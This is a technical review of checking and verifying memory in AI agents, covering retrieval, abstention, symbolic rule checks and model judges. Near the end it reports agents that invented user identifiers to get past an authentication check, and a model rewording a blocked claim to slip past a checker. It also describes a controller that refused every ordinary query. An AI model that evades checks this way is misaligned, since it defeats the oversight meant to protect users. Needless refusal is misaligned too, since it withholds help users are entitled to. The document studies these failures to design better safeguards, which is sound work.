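*Is Progressive Disclosure All You Need for Long-Context Agents?* (2026) describes a typical sequence in which BM25 and dense retrieval run in parallel and rank fusion merges their lists. A cross-encoder, a common kind of reranker, then reorders the merged list, and the top passages go to the answering model. Searching embeddings takes less computation than reranking because the system computes each passage's embedding in advance, but this means the embedding cannot depend on the question the way a reranker's score does.

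In *The Retriever Should Remember* (2026), a language model rated some of the candidate memories for relevance. Moving the highest-rated ones up the list raised accuracy from 82.2 to about 86 per cent when the system passed along ten memories, and from 87.1 to 88.5 per cent when it passed along twenty. Passing along twenty memories without reranking was therefore slightly more accurate than passing along ten with it.

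A relevant message may still not support an answer. For example, only the messages around the TAP offer show whether Dana accepted it. *Agent Memory as Recommendation* (2026) trains its reranker on search scores and features of a message's surroundings. Without the features of the surroundings, the reranker's selections were less complete by 13.4 points on one set of questions and 31.1 on another.

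### How many records to pass on

The retrieval budget is the amount of retrieved text that a system gives the answering model. A bigger budget is more likely to include the right record, but it also adds material that can mislead the model. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) measured the second effect with a list of 455 numbered statements in which later ones replace earlier ones. For example, one statement gives Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro* and a later one gives Thomas Kyd, so the correct answer under the test's rules is Kyd.

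BM25 picked statements for each of 100 questions until it reached the budget, and Qwen2.5-7B answered from them. For 74 questions, the list contained an older, conflicting statement. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Budget in tokens | Average number of statements | All questions | Fact had changed | Fact had not changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4 | 45 | 25.7 | 100 |
| 128 | 9 | 40 | 20.3 | 96.2 |
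| 256 | 17 | 36 | 16.2 | 92.3 |
| 512 | 34 | 32 | 12.2 | 88.5 |

Accuracy fell from 45 to 32 per cent even though the retrieved text included the newest statement every time. Poikarayil and colleagues confirmed that it was there afterwards by checking the retrieved text against the benchmark's answers. For the questions about changed facts, the old statement was also present at every budget, so the larger budgets only added more text around the same two statements.

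The model answered 14 questions correctly only at the smallest budget and one question correctly only at the largest. At 512 tokens, it answered ten of those 14 incorrectly and replied "unknown" to the other four.

To isolate the effect of the old statement, the researchers ran a paired test on the 74 questions about changed facts. In condition A, the model saw the newest statement and three unrelated ones. In condition B, the old statement replaced one of the unrelated ones. Both conditions had almost the same amount of text and included the instruction that higher-numbered statements replace lower ones.

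| Model | A: new and three unrelated | B: new, old and two unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74 of 74 (100%) | 33 of 74 (44.6%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 74 of 74 (100%) | 65 of 74 (87.8%) |

The two models made 50 errors in condition B, each time giving the old value. This is strong evidence that an old statement causes more errors than an unrelated one of similar length, at least for these models and facts.

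The choice of facts limits how far the result generalizes. In many of the questions, the old value is true in the real world and the new one is absurd, such as Harare as the capital of France. Without any statements to read, Qwen2.5 gave the updated answer to none of the 74 questions. As Poikarayil and colleagues acknowledge, the model may therefore answer from the old statement partly because it agrees with what the model learned in training. Dana's old travel dates would not match anything learned in training, so a test with invented people would show how much of the effect remains in such cases.

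The result was similar but weaker on a longer list of 2,310 statements, where accuracy fell from 69 per cent at 64 tokens to 58 per cent at 512. Both models are small and from the same family. The larger one scored better, which suggests that current leading models may be misled by old statements less often.

These results are consistent with the gain from passing on twenty memories instead of ten, because extra records help when the search has missed something the answer needs. In this test, the smallest budget already included the newest statement, so extra text could only distract. Garg and colleagues found a similar pattern in MemFail, where retrieving more memories helped most on questions that needed several separate facts, such as all the kinds of hat a user likes, and helped little where summaries had already lost the important detail.

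Cutting the budget can also leave out a record the agent needs. *Knowing the Store* (2026) describes a user who plans a Saturday hike and then cancels it. If a search returns the plan without the cancellation, the agent gives a false answer and has no sign that anything is missing. For Dana, a budget of one record could return the 14th without the 16th. Storing a link from each superseded record to its replacement and retrieving the two together would help.

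The model still has to choose between them, unless a program does so first. Poikarayil and colleagues recommend that systems retire superseded facts, rank them lower or label them inactive, while keeping a record of their sources. A label seems best for Dana, who might later ask which date she first had in mind.

### Questions about a stranger

No budget works when the store has nothing on the subject. MemFail tests this case with 100 short essays about invented people and 300 questions. Just over half of the questions name someone other than the person in the essay. The earlier question about Noah Brooks and shellfish is one of them.

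All four memory systems did well on these questions. But as Garg and colleagues raised the number of retrieved memories from 5 to 20, more profiles of other people reached GPT-5 mini, the answering model. It sometimes replied that it had no memory of the person, then answered from someone else's habits. Garg and colleagues attribute this error to the answering model, since the memory system had worked as usual. Filtering memories by name would have prevented it, though, provided the system returned no memories when none matched, instead of searching the whole store.

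Two details make the scores less certain. People checked 364 of the automatic grader's classifications and agreed with nearly all of them, but none of the 364 was an error by the answering model, so the check doesn't cover this kind of mistake. The essays and the supposed strangers also share a pool of only 30 names. If the store holds many essays, some of the strangers will have essays of their own, so "I don't know" may be the wrong answer.

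Dana's question is harder than one about a stranger. Her name and the subject of flights both match, and only the acceptance is missing.

### Passing on nothing

Retrieval-time abstention means the system gives the model no memory when the candidates look unsafe. The simplest version sets a minimum search score, which in An's experiments blocked many false answers but also many correct ones. *REMORA* (2026) describes a voice-based memory assistant that also declines to answer if the records don't support the generated answer. The paper presents the minimum search score as the stronger safeguard because that check doesn't rely on the model that writes the answer.

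A fixed minimum filters records only by similarity, which can mislead badly in programming. *Learning When to Remember* (Iscan, 2026) describes two faults, a locked database and an outdated database structure, that produce almost the same error messages but need different fixes. An agent that recalls the wrong fix can make things worse. The paper's controller therefore treats the search result as evidence and decides separately whether to show it to the agent.

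The controller looks at 16 features. They include the best score, its lead over the second-best, whether commands and file paths match, and how often similar memories have misled the agent before. It can then pass on one fix, pass on a summary of three, search again more narrowly or more widely, ask for feedback, abstain, or continue without memory. It learns from a reward that adds 2 points for a memory that proves correct and 0.5 for a correct abstention, and subtracts 4 for a wrong memory. If $p$ is the chance that the memory is right, and the smaller terms are left out, using it pays only when

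$$2p > 4(1-p) + 0.5(1-p)$$

which gives $p > 0.69$. A memory that is more likely right than wrong can still be too risky to use.

Iscan tested the controller by replaying 40 debugging events in each of two runs. The table gives percentages of events.

| Method | Success | Wrong memory passed on | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search | 50.0 | 17.5 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary search with a fixed abstention rule | 35.0 | 2.5 | 75.0 |
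| Iscan's controller | 62.5 | 0.0 | 35.0 |
| Best possible choices, made with the labels known | 67.5 | 0.0 | 50.0 |

When he removed abstention and the other options that avoid memory, the controller's rate of wrong memories rose from 0.0 to 17.5 per cent, the same rate as ordinary search. This was almost inevitable, because a controller that must always pass something on will do so even when every candidate is wrong. The comparison shows that abstention was necessary here, but not how well the controller would perform on new cases. The replay used no language model and relied on labels prepared in advance to determine whether each memory counted as helpful or harmful, so it doesn't show whether an agent would have repaired more code. The full controller's true rate of wrong memories could also be a few per cent, even though there were none in 80 events.

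In another test, coverage was zero because the controller abstained in all 56 cases. Abstaining was right in 32 cases (57.1 per cent) and wrong in 24 (42.9 per cent). These counts match the 32 misleading cases and 24 ordinary queries that Iscan used elsewhere, so the controller apparently refused every ordinary query as well as every misleading case. Its perfect safety score on the misleading cases is therefore weak evidence of good judgement, because a program that always refused would score the same. The replay is more encouraging, as the controller supplied a correct memory in 25 per cent of events, as often as ordinary search did.

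Fixed abstention rules also hurt retrieval. On 96 reworded queries, ordinary search ranked the right memory first 80.2 per cent of the time, but only 51.0 per cent with such a rule added. Iscan concludes that the boundary between safe use and unnecessary refusal needs better calibration.

The right place for that boundary depends on the consequences of each error. If the assistant wrongly says it has no record of Dana's travel date, she has to scroll back through her messages. If it wrongly treats TAP as her choice, it may book a flight she didn't want.

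*CAVE-Mem* (2026) abstains from reusing a past experience, even a relevant one, when its conditions don't hold in the present case. This comes closer to Dana's problem than a minimum score does, because the system should pass record 3 along but not treat it as a choice until it finds an acceptance.

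## Symbolic checks and the gap between words and rules

Searching a labelled field for Dana's acceptance is one of several symbolic checks that a system can run on an answer, or on a note before storing it. The table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Check | What a pass proves | An error that can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| The quotation occurs in the cited record | The record contains exactly those characters | "Shall I book it?" cited as proof that Dana booked |
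| The speaker and date match | The record's fields hold that speaker and that date | Dana's hotel request cited as her acceptance |
| The value has the right type | The value has a permitted form, such as a calendar date | "14 March", which Dana has since changed |
| No later record replaces it | The store holds no later entry that it links as a replacement | A change that Dana made by phone |
| The answer follows from stored facts under stated rules | Those facts and rules together imply the answer | An answer based on a false fact or an incomplete rule |

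The stronger checks catch more errors but depend on more fields that a model or a person had to fill in. Comparing a quotation with a record requires only the text, while deriving an answer requires every relevant event in a form the rules can use.

Answers often paraphrase, which leaves no quotation to look up. *MIRIX-2.0* (2026), a multi-agent memory system, has a looser check for such drafts. It flags a number or month that appears in neither the evidence nor the question, a count that disagrees with a listed count, and an answer about time that contains no time. For example, it would flag a draft telling Dana that she flies in April, because none of her messages mentions April. After flagging a draft, the system searches once more and rewrites the answer. The check ran in the paper's test software, not in the memory server.

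A type check doesn't compare the record with the history, but it can force a useful distinction. If the field for Dana's travel date accepts only a date together with "tentative" or "settled", the extracting model can't leave out how certain she is, though it can still pick the wrong word.

A link to a source doesn't show that a fact still holds. *TRACE* (2026), a system that governs memory shared among agents, checks separately whether a fact has a source and whether it is still true, because a genuine booking confirmation remains traceable after someone cancels the booking. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent has a limited number of lookups for checking notes it inherited. Each lookup returns the original record and any record that supersedes it, so the agent misses a correction only when it doesn't look up the note. A program that looked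 up every note used in an answer would prevent these misses.

### Three ways to derive an answer

A database query selects the entries that meet stated conditions, such as every acceptance that Dana wrote after 9 March. A program in Datalog, a language of if-then rules, applies its rules to the stored facts until they produce no new facts. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver takes a set of statements, which may involve numbers and dates, and searches for values that make them all true.

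Solvers are good at finding contradictions. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that adds each new answer to everything accepted so far:

$$B_t = B_{t-1} \wedge \psi_t$$

Here $B_{t-1}$ is the earlier set of statements, $\psi_t$ is the new one and $\wedge$ means "and". If no values can make $B_t$ true, the solver can return an unsat core, a smaller group of statements that conflict on their own. For Dana, that group would be "the Lisbon flight is on the 14th", "the Lisbon flight is on the 16th" and "a flight has one date". The solver can't determine which date to drop. If nobody had written the statement that a flight has one date, the solver would find no conflict.

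Every memory system reviewed in the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) can write and retrieve memories, but none fully supports handling conflicts or verifying memories against evidence. *NeuSymMS* (2026) is one attempt to address this. A model extracts facts as triples (a subject, a relation and an object), and a program manages them using explicit if-then rules. Its developers have published a plan for measuring the benefit but no results.

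### The rule for Dana's question

To answer Dana's question with a rule, the store needs to label what each message does.

| Record | Speaker | Act | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dana | States a plan | None |
| 2 | Dana | Changes a date | None |
| 3 | Assistant | Makes an offer | TAP |
| 4 | Dana | Makes a request | None |

A rule for choosing an airline might then be

$$\text{chose}(a) \;\leftarrow\; \text{offer}(i, a),\quad \text{accept}(j, i),\quad j > i,\quad \text{not withdrawn}(j)$$

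In words, Dana chose airline $a$ if record $i$ offers $a$, a later record $j$ accepts that offer, and she hasn't withdrawn the acceptance. The program finds one offer, with $i = 3$ and $a$ = TAP. It then looks for an acceptance that points to record 3, finds none and returns "no record".

The assistant should report that result as it stands. Telling Dana "You didn't choose an airline" would assume that anything missing from the store is false, which programmers call the closed-world assumption.

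### If Dana had said "sounds fine"

Suppose the message in record 4 instead reads, "Sounds fine. Can you find me a hotel near the river?" The rule stays the same, but a model has to decide which act the new words perform.

| How the model reads "Sounds fine" | Act stored for record 4 | What the program returns |
|---|---|---|
| Dana accepts the offer | Accepts record 3 | TAP |
| Dana likes the flight but hasn't decided | Comments on record 3 | No record |
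| Dana accepts for now | Accepts record 3, tentatively | Depends on whether the rule counts tentative acceptances |

Every check in the first table passes on all three readings. The words "Sounds fine" are in record 4, Dana wrote them on 9 March, each act is a permitted value, and no later record replaces any of them. The program also applies its rule correctly each time. The main objection to symbolic checks is that their guarantees start only after something has turned words into fields, and the fields may already contain the error that matters. The translation gap is the difference between what people say and what the fields hold.

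Two people reading the conversation could disagree about what Dana meant, so a better model wouldn't close the gap here. The assistant can close it by asking her. If it shows her a button marked "Book TAP, 16 March", her click fills the field without interpretation. A receipt from the booking tool does the same.

In the verifier that He, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Grounded Continuation*, much can depend on how a model interprets the messages in a conversation. The model assigns each message to one or more of eight operations, which a program uses to maintain a map of what each claim rests on and whether it still stands. To check a new statement, the program follows the links back from the statement's record through everything it rests on. It accepts the statement only if all of those claims still stand, and treats a statement with no record as ungrounded.

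Two of the eight operations, "observe" and "resolve", commit a claim to the map. Others, such as "support", only make a claim more plausible. "Sounds fine" could reasonably count as either "resolve" or "support", but only "resolve" would commit TAP as Dana's choice. The researchers prove that the program accepts a statement exactly when every claim it rests on is in good standing. But the proof starts with a finished map and a statement already matched to a record, so it doesn't cover mistakes in building the map or matching the statement.

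On a benchmark of changing facts, the verifier raised accuracy on simple questions from between 46 and 95 per cent, depending on the answering model, to between 94 and 98 per cent. But the program received those updates already translated into structured form. The verifier also beat ordinary retrieval when GPT-4o had to work out every update from the raw text, which is closer to what Dana's assistant would face.

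### How often the translation goes wrong

The closest evidence on remarks like "sounds fine" is Kwon's finding that Mem0 and LangMem turned a casual remark into a confidently stated fact. A type check would have accepted that fact because it had a proper subject and value.

Researchers have measured translation into formal languages more directly in planning, mathematics and law. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, cites a benchmark called Planetarium, in which models translate descriptions of planning problems into PDDL, a language that planning programs can read. Of GPT-4o's translations, 96.1 per cent were valid PDDL, but only 24.8 per cent had the right meaning. The best fine-tuned model reached 34.2 per cent on meaning. A program that checked only validity would therefore have passed nearly three wrong GPT-4o translations for every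 right one.

The gap was smaller for mathematical statements. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), an agent translated them into the proof language Lean. Lean accepted 87.2 per cent of the translations, but a model judge rated only 57.7 per cent as faithful to the original. Human reviewers attributed 23.8 of the 29.5 percentage points between these figures to translation errors. Across eight systems, the gap ranged from 1.3 to 29.5 points.

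*Know Your Limits* (2026) tested legal reasoning by having models write code for the SMT solver Z3. Each model had up to three attempts to repair code that failed. A Claude model ended with no invalid code but got 25.5 per cent of the classifications wrong. A DeepSeek model got 54.7 per cent wrong, and 23.6 per cent of its code remained invalid.

Sending error messages back to the model mostly fixes the form of its output. An error message can show that a bracket is missing, but not that Dana was only being polite. In *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026), running models in a loop with the proof checker made more of their output compile but didn't raise the share that passed the full test. In *Beyond Compilation*, Lean's feedback did improve faithfulness, but nearly half of the extra translations that compiled had the wrong meaning.

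These rates are a poor estimate of how often Dana's assistant would go wrong, because choosing one of five or six labels for a short message is much easier than writing a planning problem. Newer models also seem to make fewer of these errors. Reviewers checked 54 translations that the judge in *Beyond Compilation* had rejected, all by two recent models, and classed only four as translation errors. But in Dana's case too, the computer's acceptance of a translation is weak evidence that its meaning is right.

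### The model extracts and a program decides

If a model has to do the reading, a system can at least limit it to that. Reddy and Challaram (2026), in *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory*, built a system in which a model pulls candidate answers out of the retrieved text and a program chooses among them. They write the two steps as

$$K = E(q, R), \qquad \hat{y} = A_\pi(K)$$

where $q$ is the question, $R$ the retrieved text, $E$ the extracting model, $K$ its list of candidates, and $A_\pi$ the program that applies a policy $\pi$ to produce the answer $\hat{y}$.

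Their main test uses the same kind of numbered list as Poikarayil and colleagues, where later facts replace earlier ones. BM25 retrieves ten facts. The model must return every fact whose subject and relation match the question, along with its number, without choosing among them. The program returns the answer with the highest number, or "no answer" if the list is empty. For the date of Dana's flight, the model would return the 14th from record 1 and the 16th from record 2, and the program would choose the 16th.

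The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four list lengths, with 100 questions per length. The first three rows use GPT-4o mini.

| Method | 6,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 262,000 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers directly | 63 | 70 | 75 | 61 | 67.2 |
| Model extracts, then a model chooses | 70 | 75 | 77 | 82 | 76.0 |
| Model extracts, then a program chooses | 71 | 78 | 81 | 82 | 78.0 |
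| The same with GPT-4o | 99 | 92 | 95 | 93 | 94.8 |

All the GPT-4o mini methods used the same ten retrieved facts, so the 10.8-point improvement from the first row to the third can't come from better search. Most of it comes from extracting candidates before choosing. Replacing the model with a program in the second step added only 2.0 points on average, and nothing on the longest list. Once the candidates were in a clean list, the model could usually find the highest number itself.

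A weakness of the comparison is that several things changed at once. The model that answered directly ran at a temperature of 0.7, which adds randomness to its output, while the extracting model ran at 0. The prompt and output format changed too. Reddy and Challaram acknowledge that they can't say how much each change contributed. Running the direct-answer model at temperature 0 would have been an easy control to add.

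In Reddy and Challaram's tests, the model found two or more candidates for the program to choose between in only 205 of the 400 cases, and the program's answer was right in 196 of those. About 79 of the system's 88 errors happened when the program had at most one candidate. No rule for choosing could have prevented those errors, because the right fact was either missing from the search results or lost in extraction. Of about 30 errors that Reddy and Challaram examined, roughly a quarter involved the wrong subject, another quarter involved a relation that didn't quite match the question, and about a tenth came from an extractor so strict that it returned nothing.

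The strictness also causes errors. The two-step system correctly answered 21.3 per cent of questions that the direct method got wrong, but it missed 10.5 per cent that the direct method got right.

On the longest list, Reddy and Challaram's system scored 82 per cent using GPT-4o mini and 93 per cent using GPT-4o. The best published memory system had scored 54 per cent, and GPT-4o reading the whole list had scored 60. Reddy and Challaram point out that the published systems are general-purpose, whereas theirs was built around the one rule that this task needs.

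Questions that chain several facts were much harder. For these, a model first splits the question into steps, and the system resolves any conflict at each step before moving on. On the longest list, GPT-4o mini scored 27 per cent and GPT-4o scored 41 per cent, while the published systems scored at most 7 per cent. Most failures began with a wrong extraction in the first step, which made the later steps wrong too. With o4-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, splitting the question lowered accuracy from 80 to 52 per cent on the shortest list but raised it from 14 to 42 per cent on the next shortest.

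The advantage disappeared on real chat questions. Reddy and Challaram applied the rule "the newest timestamp wins" to 45 LongMemEval questions about changed facts. The two-step system got 26 right and the direct method got 29, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The direct method got five questions right that the two-step system missed. Three needed a yes or no, one asked for the value before the current one, and one required combining events over a period. If Dana asked for an earlier value, such as the date she first had in mind, a program that always picks the newest record would return the 16th.

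The airline question shows the limit of the design. If the extractor correctly returns nothing, the program outputs "no answer". If the extractor instead returns TAP from record 3 as a candidate, the program picks it because it is the only candidate.

### Checks before a memory changes

Reddy and Challaram's program acts when the agent answers. A system can also run checks earlier, before a bad note reaches the store. *Verifiable Memory* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent called VerMem that manages its memory through seven operations. A model proposes an operation and its details, and the system tests the proposal before anything changes. It checks that the operation exists, the required details are present, any entry referred to exists, the source supports the proposal, and the result fits the space available.

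For each operation, ordinary program logic can determine whether the conditions in the middle column are met. Those in the right column involve a judgement about meaning or value.

| Operation | Conditions on fields and limits | Conditions on meaning or value |
|---|---|---|
| Add a memory | Some content, and no copy of an active entry | The content has support |
| Update a memory | The entry exists | Current evidence supports the revision |
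| Delete a memory | The entry exists | The deletion is justified |
| Retrieve a memory into the context | The entry is still active and fits | None |
| Remove text from the context | The text is in the context | The agent doesn't need it as evidence |
| Restore earlier text | It comes from the same task and fits | None |
| Summarise part of the context | The summary is shorter and fits | The summary is faithful |

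If a proposal fails, the store and the context do not change. The system records the failed command and the reason in the task's history, and the agent continues. An update creates a new version and keeps the old one, and a deletion only hides an entry from ordinary retrieval, so someone can still reverse a wrong change that passes the checks.

These checks would stop the assistant from updating an airline entry that doesn't exist. A proposal to add "Dana chose TAP" with record 3 as its source is harder to check. The content isn't empty, the source exists and the store doesn't already contain the entry, but comparing strings can't determine whether record 3 supports the claim.

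VerMem's scores don't show how much its execution checks help. With Qwen2.5-7B, it averaged 48.0 across five benchmarks, compared with 41.8 for a version trained without feedback from two model-based verifiers. Both versions had the same execution checks, so the difference reflects the training feedback. The verifiers don't run when the agent is in use. The memory also started empty for every task, so the experiments don't test whether a false note stays in memory from one week to the next. Sun and colleagues list conflicting memories among the conditions they haven't tested.

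### Failures that need no attacker

Even when nobody is trying to fool it, a checker can fail, often by rejecting something true. Suppose Dana did reply "Yes, book it", and the assistant stored "Dana accepted TAP" with only that reply as its source. The reply doesn't name an airline, so a checker that reads only the reply rejects the note. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) separates notes with incomplete citations from notes with no support. It uses BM25 to find up to 12 earlier passages, adds them to the evidence, and judges the unchanged note again. In Dana's case, the wider search would probably find the TAP offer, and the note would pass.

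Correct answers that require arithmetic can also look unsupported. If Dana asks how many days her flight moved, the answer is two, but neither message contains that number, so a check like the one in *MIRIX-2.0* could flag the answer. In that system, a false alarm leads to at most one more search and one more model call, but a checker that blocked flagged answers would keep the correct one from Dana.

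Rules can also leave out a case. The rule for Dana's choice requires an offer. If she writes "I've booked Lufthansa myself" when nobody offered it, the program returns "no record" even though the record is there. A second rule for choices that Dana announces would fix this, once someone notices that it's missing. *MANTRA* (2026), which builds tests of whether agents follow written procedures, uses a solver to find missing cases. The solver compares a set of checks with a separate model of the procedure, searching for a sequence of events that satisfies one but not the other. Given one rule set that requires an offer and another that doesn't, it could produce Dana's Lufthansa message as a case on which they disagree. A person still has to decide which is right, and the solver finds nothing if both sets leave out the same case.

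Having a model write the rules introduces new errors. According to *RuleMem* (2026), which answers questions using rules drawn from past conversations, models simply asked for rules often produce ones that are too general or invented. For example, after seeing Dana accept a few offers by moving on to hotels, a model might propose the rule that a hotel request always counts as acceptance.

A quotation can be accurate and still fail to support the claim. "TAP has a direct flight that morning" is in record 3, but it isn't evidence of a choice. One remedy is to restrict what each source can be used to prove. Spencer's software library, Veracium, never presents a claim as true if its only support is text written by a third party. It can show such a claim only if it is labeled as unverified. A note that mixes sources gets the trust level of the weakest one. A similar rule could prevent the assistant's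 own messages from counting as evidence of what Dana decided. Spencer tested the library internally by replaying 200 public conversations, but he doesn't present this as evidence that it is ready for general use.

Another remedy is to send only the hard cases to a model. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) does this in a system that grades agents' work. A program compares exact claims, such as a stored amount of money, with the source. Claims that need interpretation go to a separate model, which receives only the claim and the cited passage. The system rejects any claim whose source it can't retrieve. The separate model would probably identify record 3 as a question from the assistant, but its verdict is not a symbolic check and can be wrong in the same ways as other model judges' verdicts.

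An SMT solver may find values that fit, establish that none exist, or return "unknown", for example when it runs out of time. A system that checks only whether the solver found a contradiction will treat "unknown" as a pass. It's safer to count an undecided check as failed, as Sanayei and colleagues do when their system uses up its budget, though this turns some true answers into refusals. Simpler tools avoid most of the problem. A basic Datalog program always finishes on a finite store. In the verifier built by He and colleagues, finding everything that depends on a withdrawn claim takes less than a microsecond after 2,000 messages. Dana's question needs only one short query, but exhaustively checking a whole plan takes much more computation. Dantas and colleagues report that existing systems handle plans of only 5 to 30 actions.

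Finally, a system may answer even after a check correctly shows that it shouldn't. When a step in a chained question finds no answer, Reddy and Challaram's published code stops and returns the last answer it did find. If Dana asks "Who is my manager's manager?" and the store contains only her manager, the code returns her manager. This false recall comes entirely from ordinary program logic. It may not be rare, because about one in seven planned steps in their tests never ran. Returning "no answer" whenever any step fails would fix the problem, but their benchmark gives little reason to make this change, since every question has an answer and a refusal scores no better than a mistake.

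Models can also work around a refusal. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of agents handling customer transactions, in which a checker blocked up to 94 per cent of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly, partly because they made up user identifiers to get past an authentication check. This is only one study of actions rather than memories. The survey also describes Agent-C, which gives the model a permitted action in place of a forbidden one. With GPT-5, it raised compliance with the rules from 83.7 to 100 per cent and task success from 66.1 to 70.6 per cent.

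The same approach would suit Dana's assistant. If a checker only blocks the sentence "You chose TAP", the model may write "You went with TAP". The program could supply the reply itself: "I suggested TAP on 9 March, and I have no record that you accepted."

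## Model judges and tests against the environment

Two other kinds of verification can help with questions that comparing fields cannot answer, such as what Dana meant by "sounds fine" or whether TAP has moved her flight since she last mentioned it. A model judge is a language model that checks whether the source of a memory or an answer supports it. If the assistant writes "You pushed your trip back two days", no quotation will match, but a judge given records 1 and 2 can infer that the sentence is correct. A test against the environment checks the current state of the world instead of the old records, for example by querying TAP's timetable.

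### Checking notes against the conversation

*Beyond Static Summarization* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes ProMem, which uses models to check each note before storing it. One model drafts notes from a conversation while another separately extracts events. If an event doesn't closely resemble any note, the system adds it to the draft, which then goes through a four-step fact check.

1. The system matches each note to the most relevant turn of the dialogue.
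2. An entailment model, a small model trained to decide whether one text implies another, contradicts it or leaves it open, compares the note with that turn. If the turn implies the note, the system keeps it.
3. Otherwise, a language model splits the note into atomic facts, each containing a single piece of information. The entailment model compares each fact with the same turn.
4. A language model revises or discards the facts that fail.

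Splitting a note lets the system keep the correct parts when another part is wrong. If the draft contained "Dana wants a hotel near the river in Porto", the system could keep the hotel and the river, which come from record 4, and drop Porto.

On the HaluMem benchmark, ProMem recovered 81.37 per cent of the real memory points, and 94.68 per cent of its notes were accurate. Mem0 scored 42.91 and 86.26 per cent on the same measures. MemOS answered more questions correctly than ProMem (67.23 against 63.43 per cent). The paper also reports that MemOS recovered more of the memory points, at 84.81 per cent, but this figure is probably a misprint. The combined score beside it fits the 74.07 per cent in the original HaluMem results, which would mean ProMem recovered more than MemOS.

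Yang and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time. The table gives percentages.

| Version | Accurate notes | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One extraction pass, no checks | 92.64 | 50.60 | 25.13 | 24.27 |
| ProMem without the fact check | 93.43 | 60.35 | 21.40 | 18.25 |
| Full ProMem | 94.68 | 63.43 | 17.43 | 19.14 |

The fact check cut wrong answers by 4.0 points and increased omissions by only 0.9 points. However, it left most of the inaccurate notes in place, reducing their share only from 6.57 to 5.32 per cent.

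Yang and colleagues don't report HaluMem's score for planted items, the false details that an assistant mentions and the user never confirms. That score would come closest to testing Dana's airline question. On LongMemEval-S, ProMem answered 72.12 per cent of all questions correctly, compared with 65.09 per cent for plain search over the raw conversation. But on questions about what the assistant had said, ProMem scored 42.67 per cent and raw search 98.21 per cent. A judge that checks notes can't help when no note records the assistant's suggestion. Yang and colleagues also leave updating and forgetting to future work.

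### When the judge repeats the mistake

Suppose the draft note is "Dana flies to Lisbon on 14 March". The entailment model should judge this unsettled by record 1, because Dana said "probably". The language model that makes the final decision then has to account for the same word. Its instructions cover correcting details such as a wrong date and discarding claims that the dialogue doesn't support, but they don't mention certainty or who was speaking.

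A judge helps most when its mistakes differ from the extractor's. Suppose an extractor drops the hedge from 10 notes in 100. If the judge misses a fifth of errors at random, about two bad notes would remain. If it ignores "probably" for the same reason the extractor did, all ten would remain. ProMem's small entailment model provides some independence, but a language model can overrule it on the notes it flags, and nothing reviews the notes that the entailment model passes.

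A judge also needs to see enough of the source. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a user refers to extreme sports as "these activities". A correct note naming the sports could fail ProMem's fact check if the matched turn contains only "these activities". For Dana's airline, the judge should see the offer and everything she wrote afterwards.

### Keeping the verdict with the memory

Systems usually discard a judge's scores after storing or rejecting a memory. *MemGuard* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) attaches the scores to the memory and uses them again later. It stores lessons from an agent's past tasks rather than facts about a user.

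After each task, the judge reads the log and gives four scores from 1 to 5. They cover whether the agent completed the task, whether the evidence supports the result, whether the agent's actions were valid, and whether the lesson would apply elsewhere. The judge sees only what the agent could see, such as error messages and public test results. For one reading of the log, the reward is

$$R = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{j=1}^{4}\sum_{v=1}^{5} p_j(v)\,\frac{v-1}{4}$$

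where $p_j(v)$ is the probability that the judge gives to score $v$ on criterion $j$. In one of the paper's examples, an agent filtered a table and edited the first row without checking that it was the right one. The website confirmed the edit, but the judge gave scores of 3, 3, 3 and 2. If the judge put all its probability on those scores, the reward would be (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.25)/4 = 0.44. A memory needs at least 0.70, and a confidence of at least 0.60, before the agent can use it as advice. MemGuard instead kept a provisional warning to check the row's identity. In borderline cases, the judge can read the log twice more, once for evidence and once for risks.

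Each memory is stored with its reward, confidence, label and time of verification. These fields help rank doubtful memories lower in searches and decide which of two conflicting memories to keep. The prompt also tells the agent not to treat memories as ground truth.

Wang and colleagues compared MemGuard with ReasoningBank, an earlier system for storing lessons, and with a one-time filter that uses the judge only to decide what to store. The benchmarks cover command-line work, software repairs and two kinds of website task. The table gives success rates for Qwen-3.5-Plus, counted by step for Mind2Web and by task for the others. For the last two rows, the researchers corrupted 30 per cent of the judge's labels at random.

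| Method | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified | WebArena | Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 60.8 | 76.6 | 44.2 | 42.3 |
| ReasoningBank | 64.6 | 80.1 | 50.5 | 46.2 |
| One-time filter | 64.8 | 81.9 | 52.0 | 50.0 |
| MemGuard | 67.4 | 83.6 | 58.4 | 51.8 |
| One-time filter, corrupted labels | 59.5 | 76.0 | 43.5 | 46.0 |
| MemGuard, corrupted labels | 63.5 | 79.4 | 52.1 | 49.4 |

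MemGuard beat the filter by 1.1 to 6.4 points in all 16 combinations of four models and four benchmarks. Unlike the filter, it also merges duplicates and archives old memories, so the gap can't all come from keeping the scores. But when MemGuard ranked memories by meaning alone, it did worse than the filter on all four benchmarks with this model. That suggests the scores matter most at retrieval.

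With randomly corrupted labels, the filter did worse than no memory on three benchmarks, while MemGuard stayed ahead on all four. Systematic errors are harder to handle. If a judge always misses the same problem, it gives bad memories high scores, and MemGuard then ranks them higher in every later search. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their design offers no guarantee against such errors.

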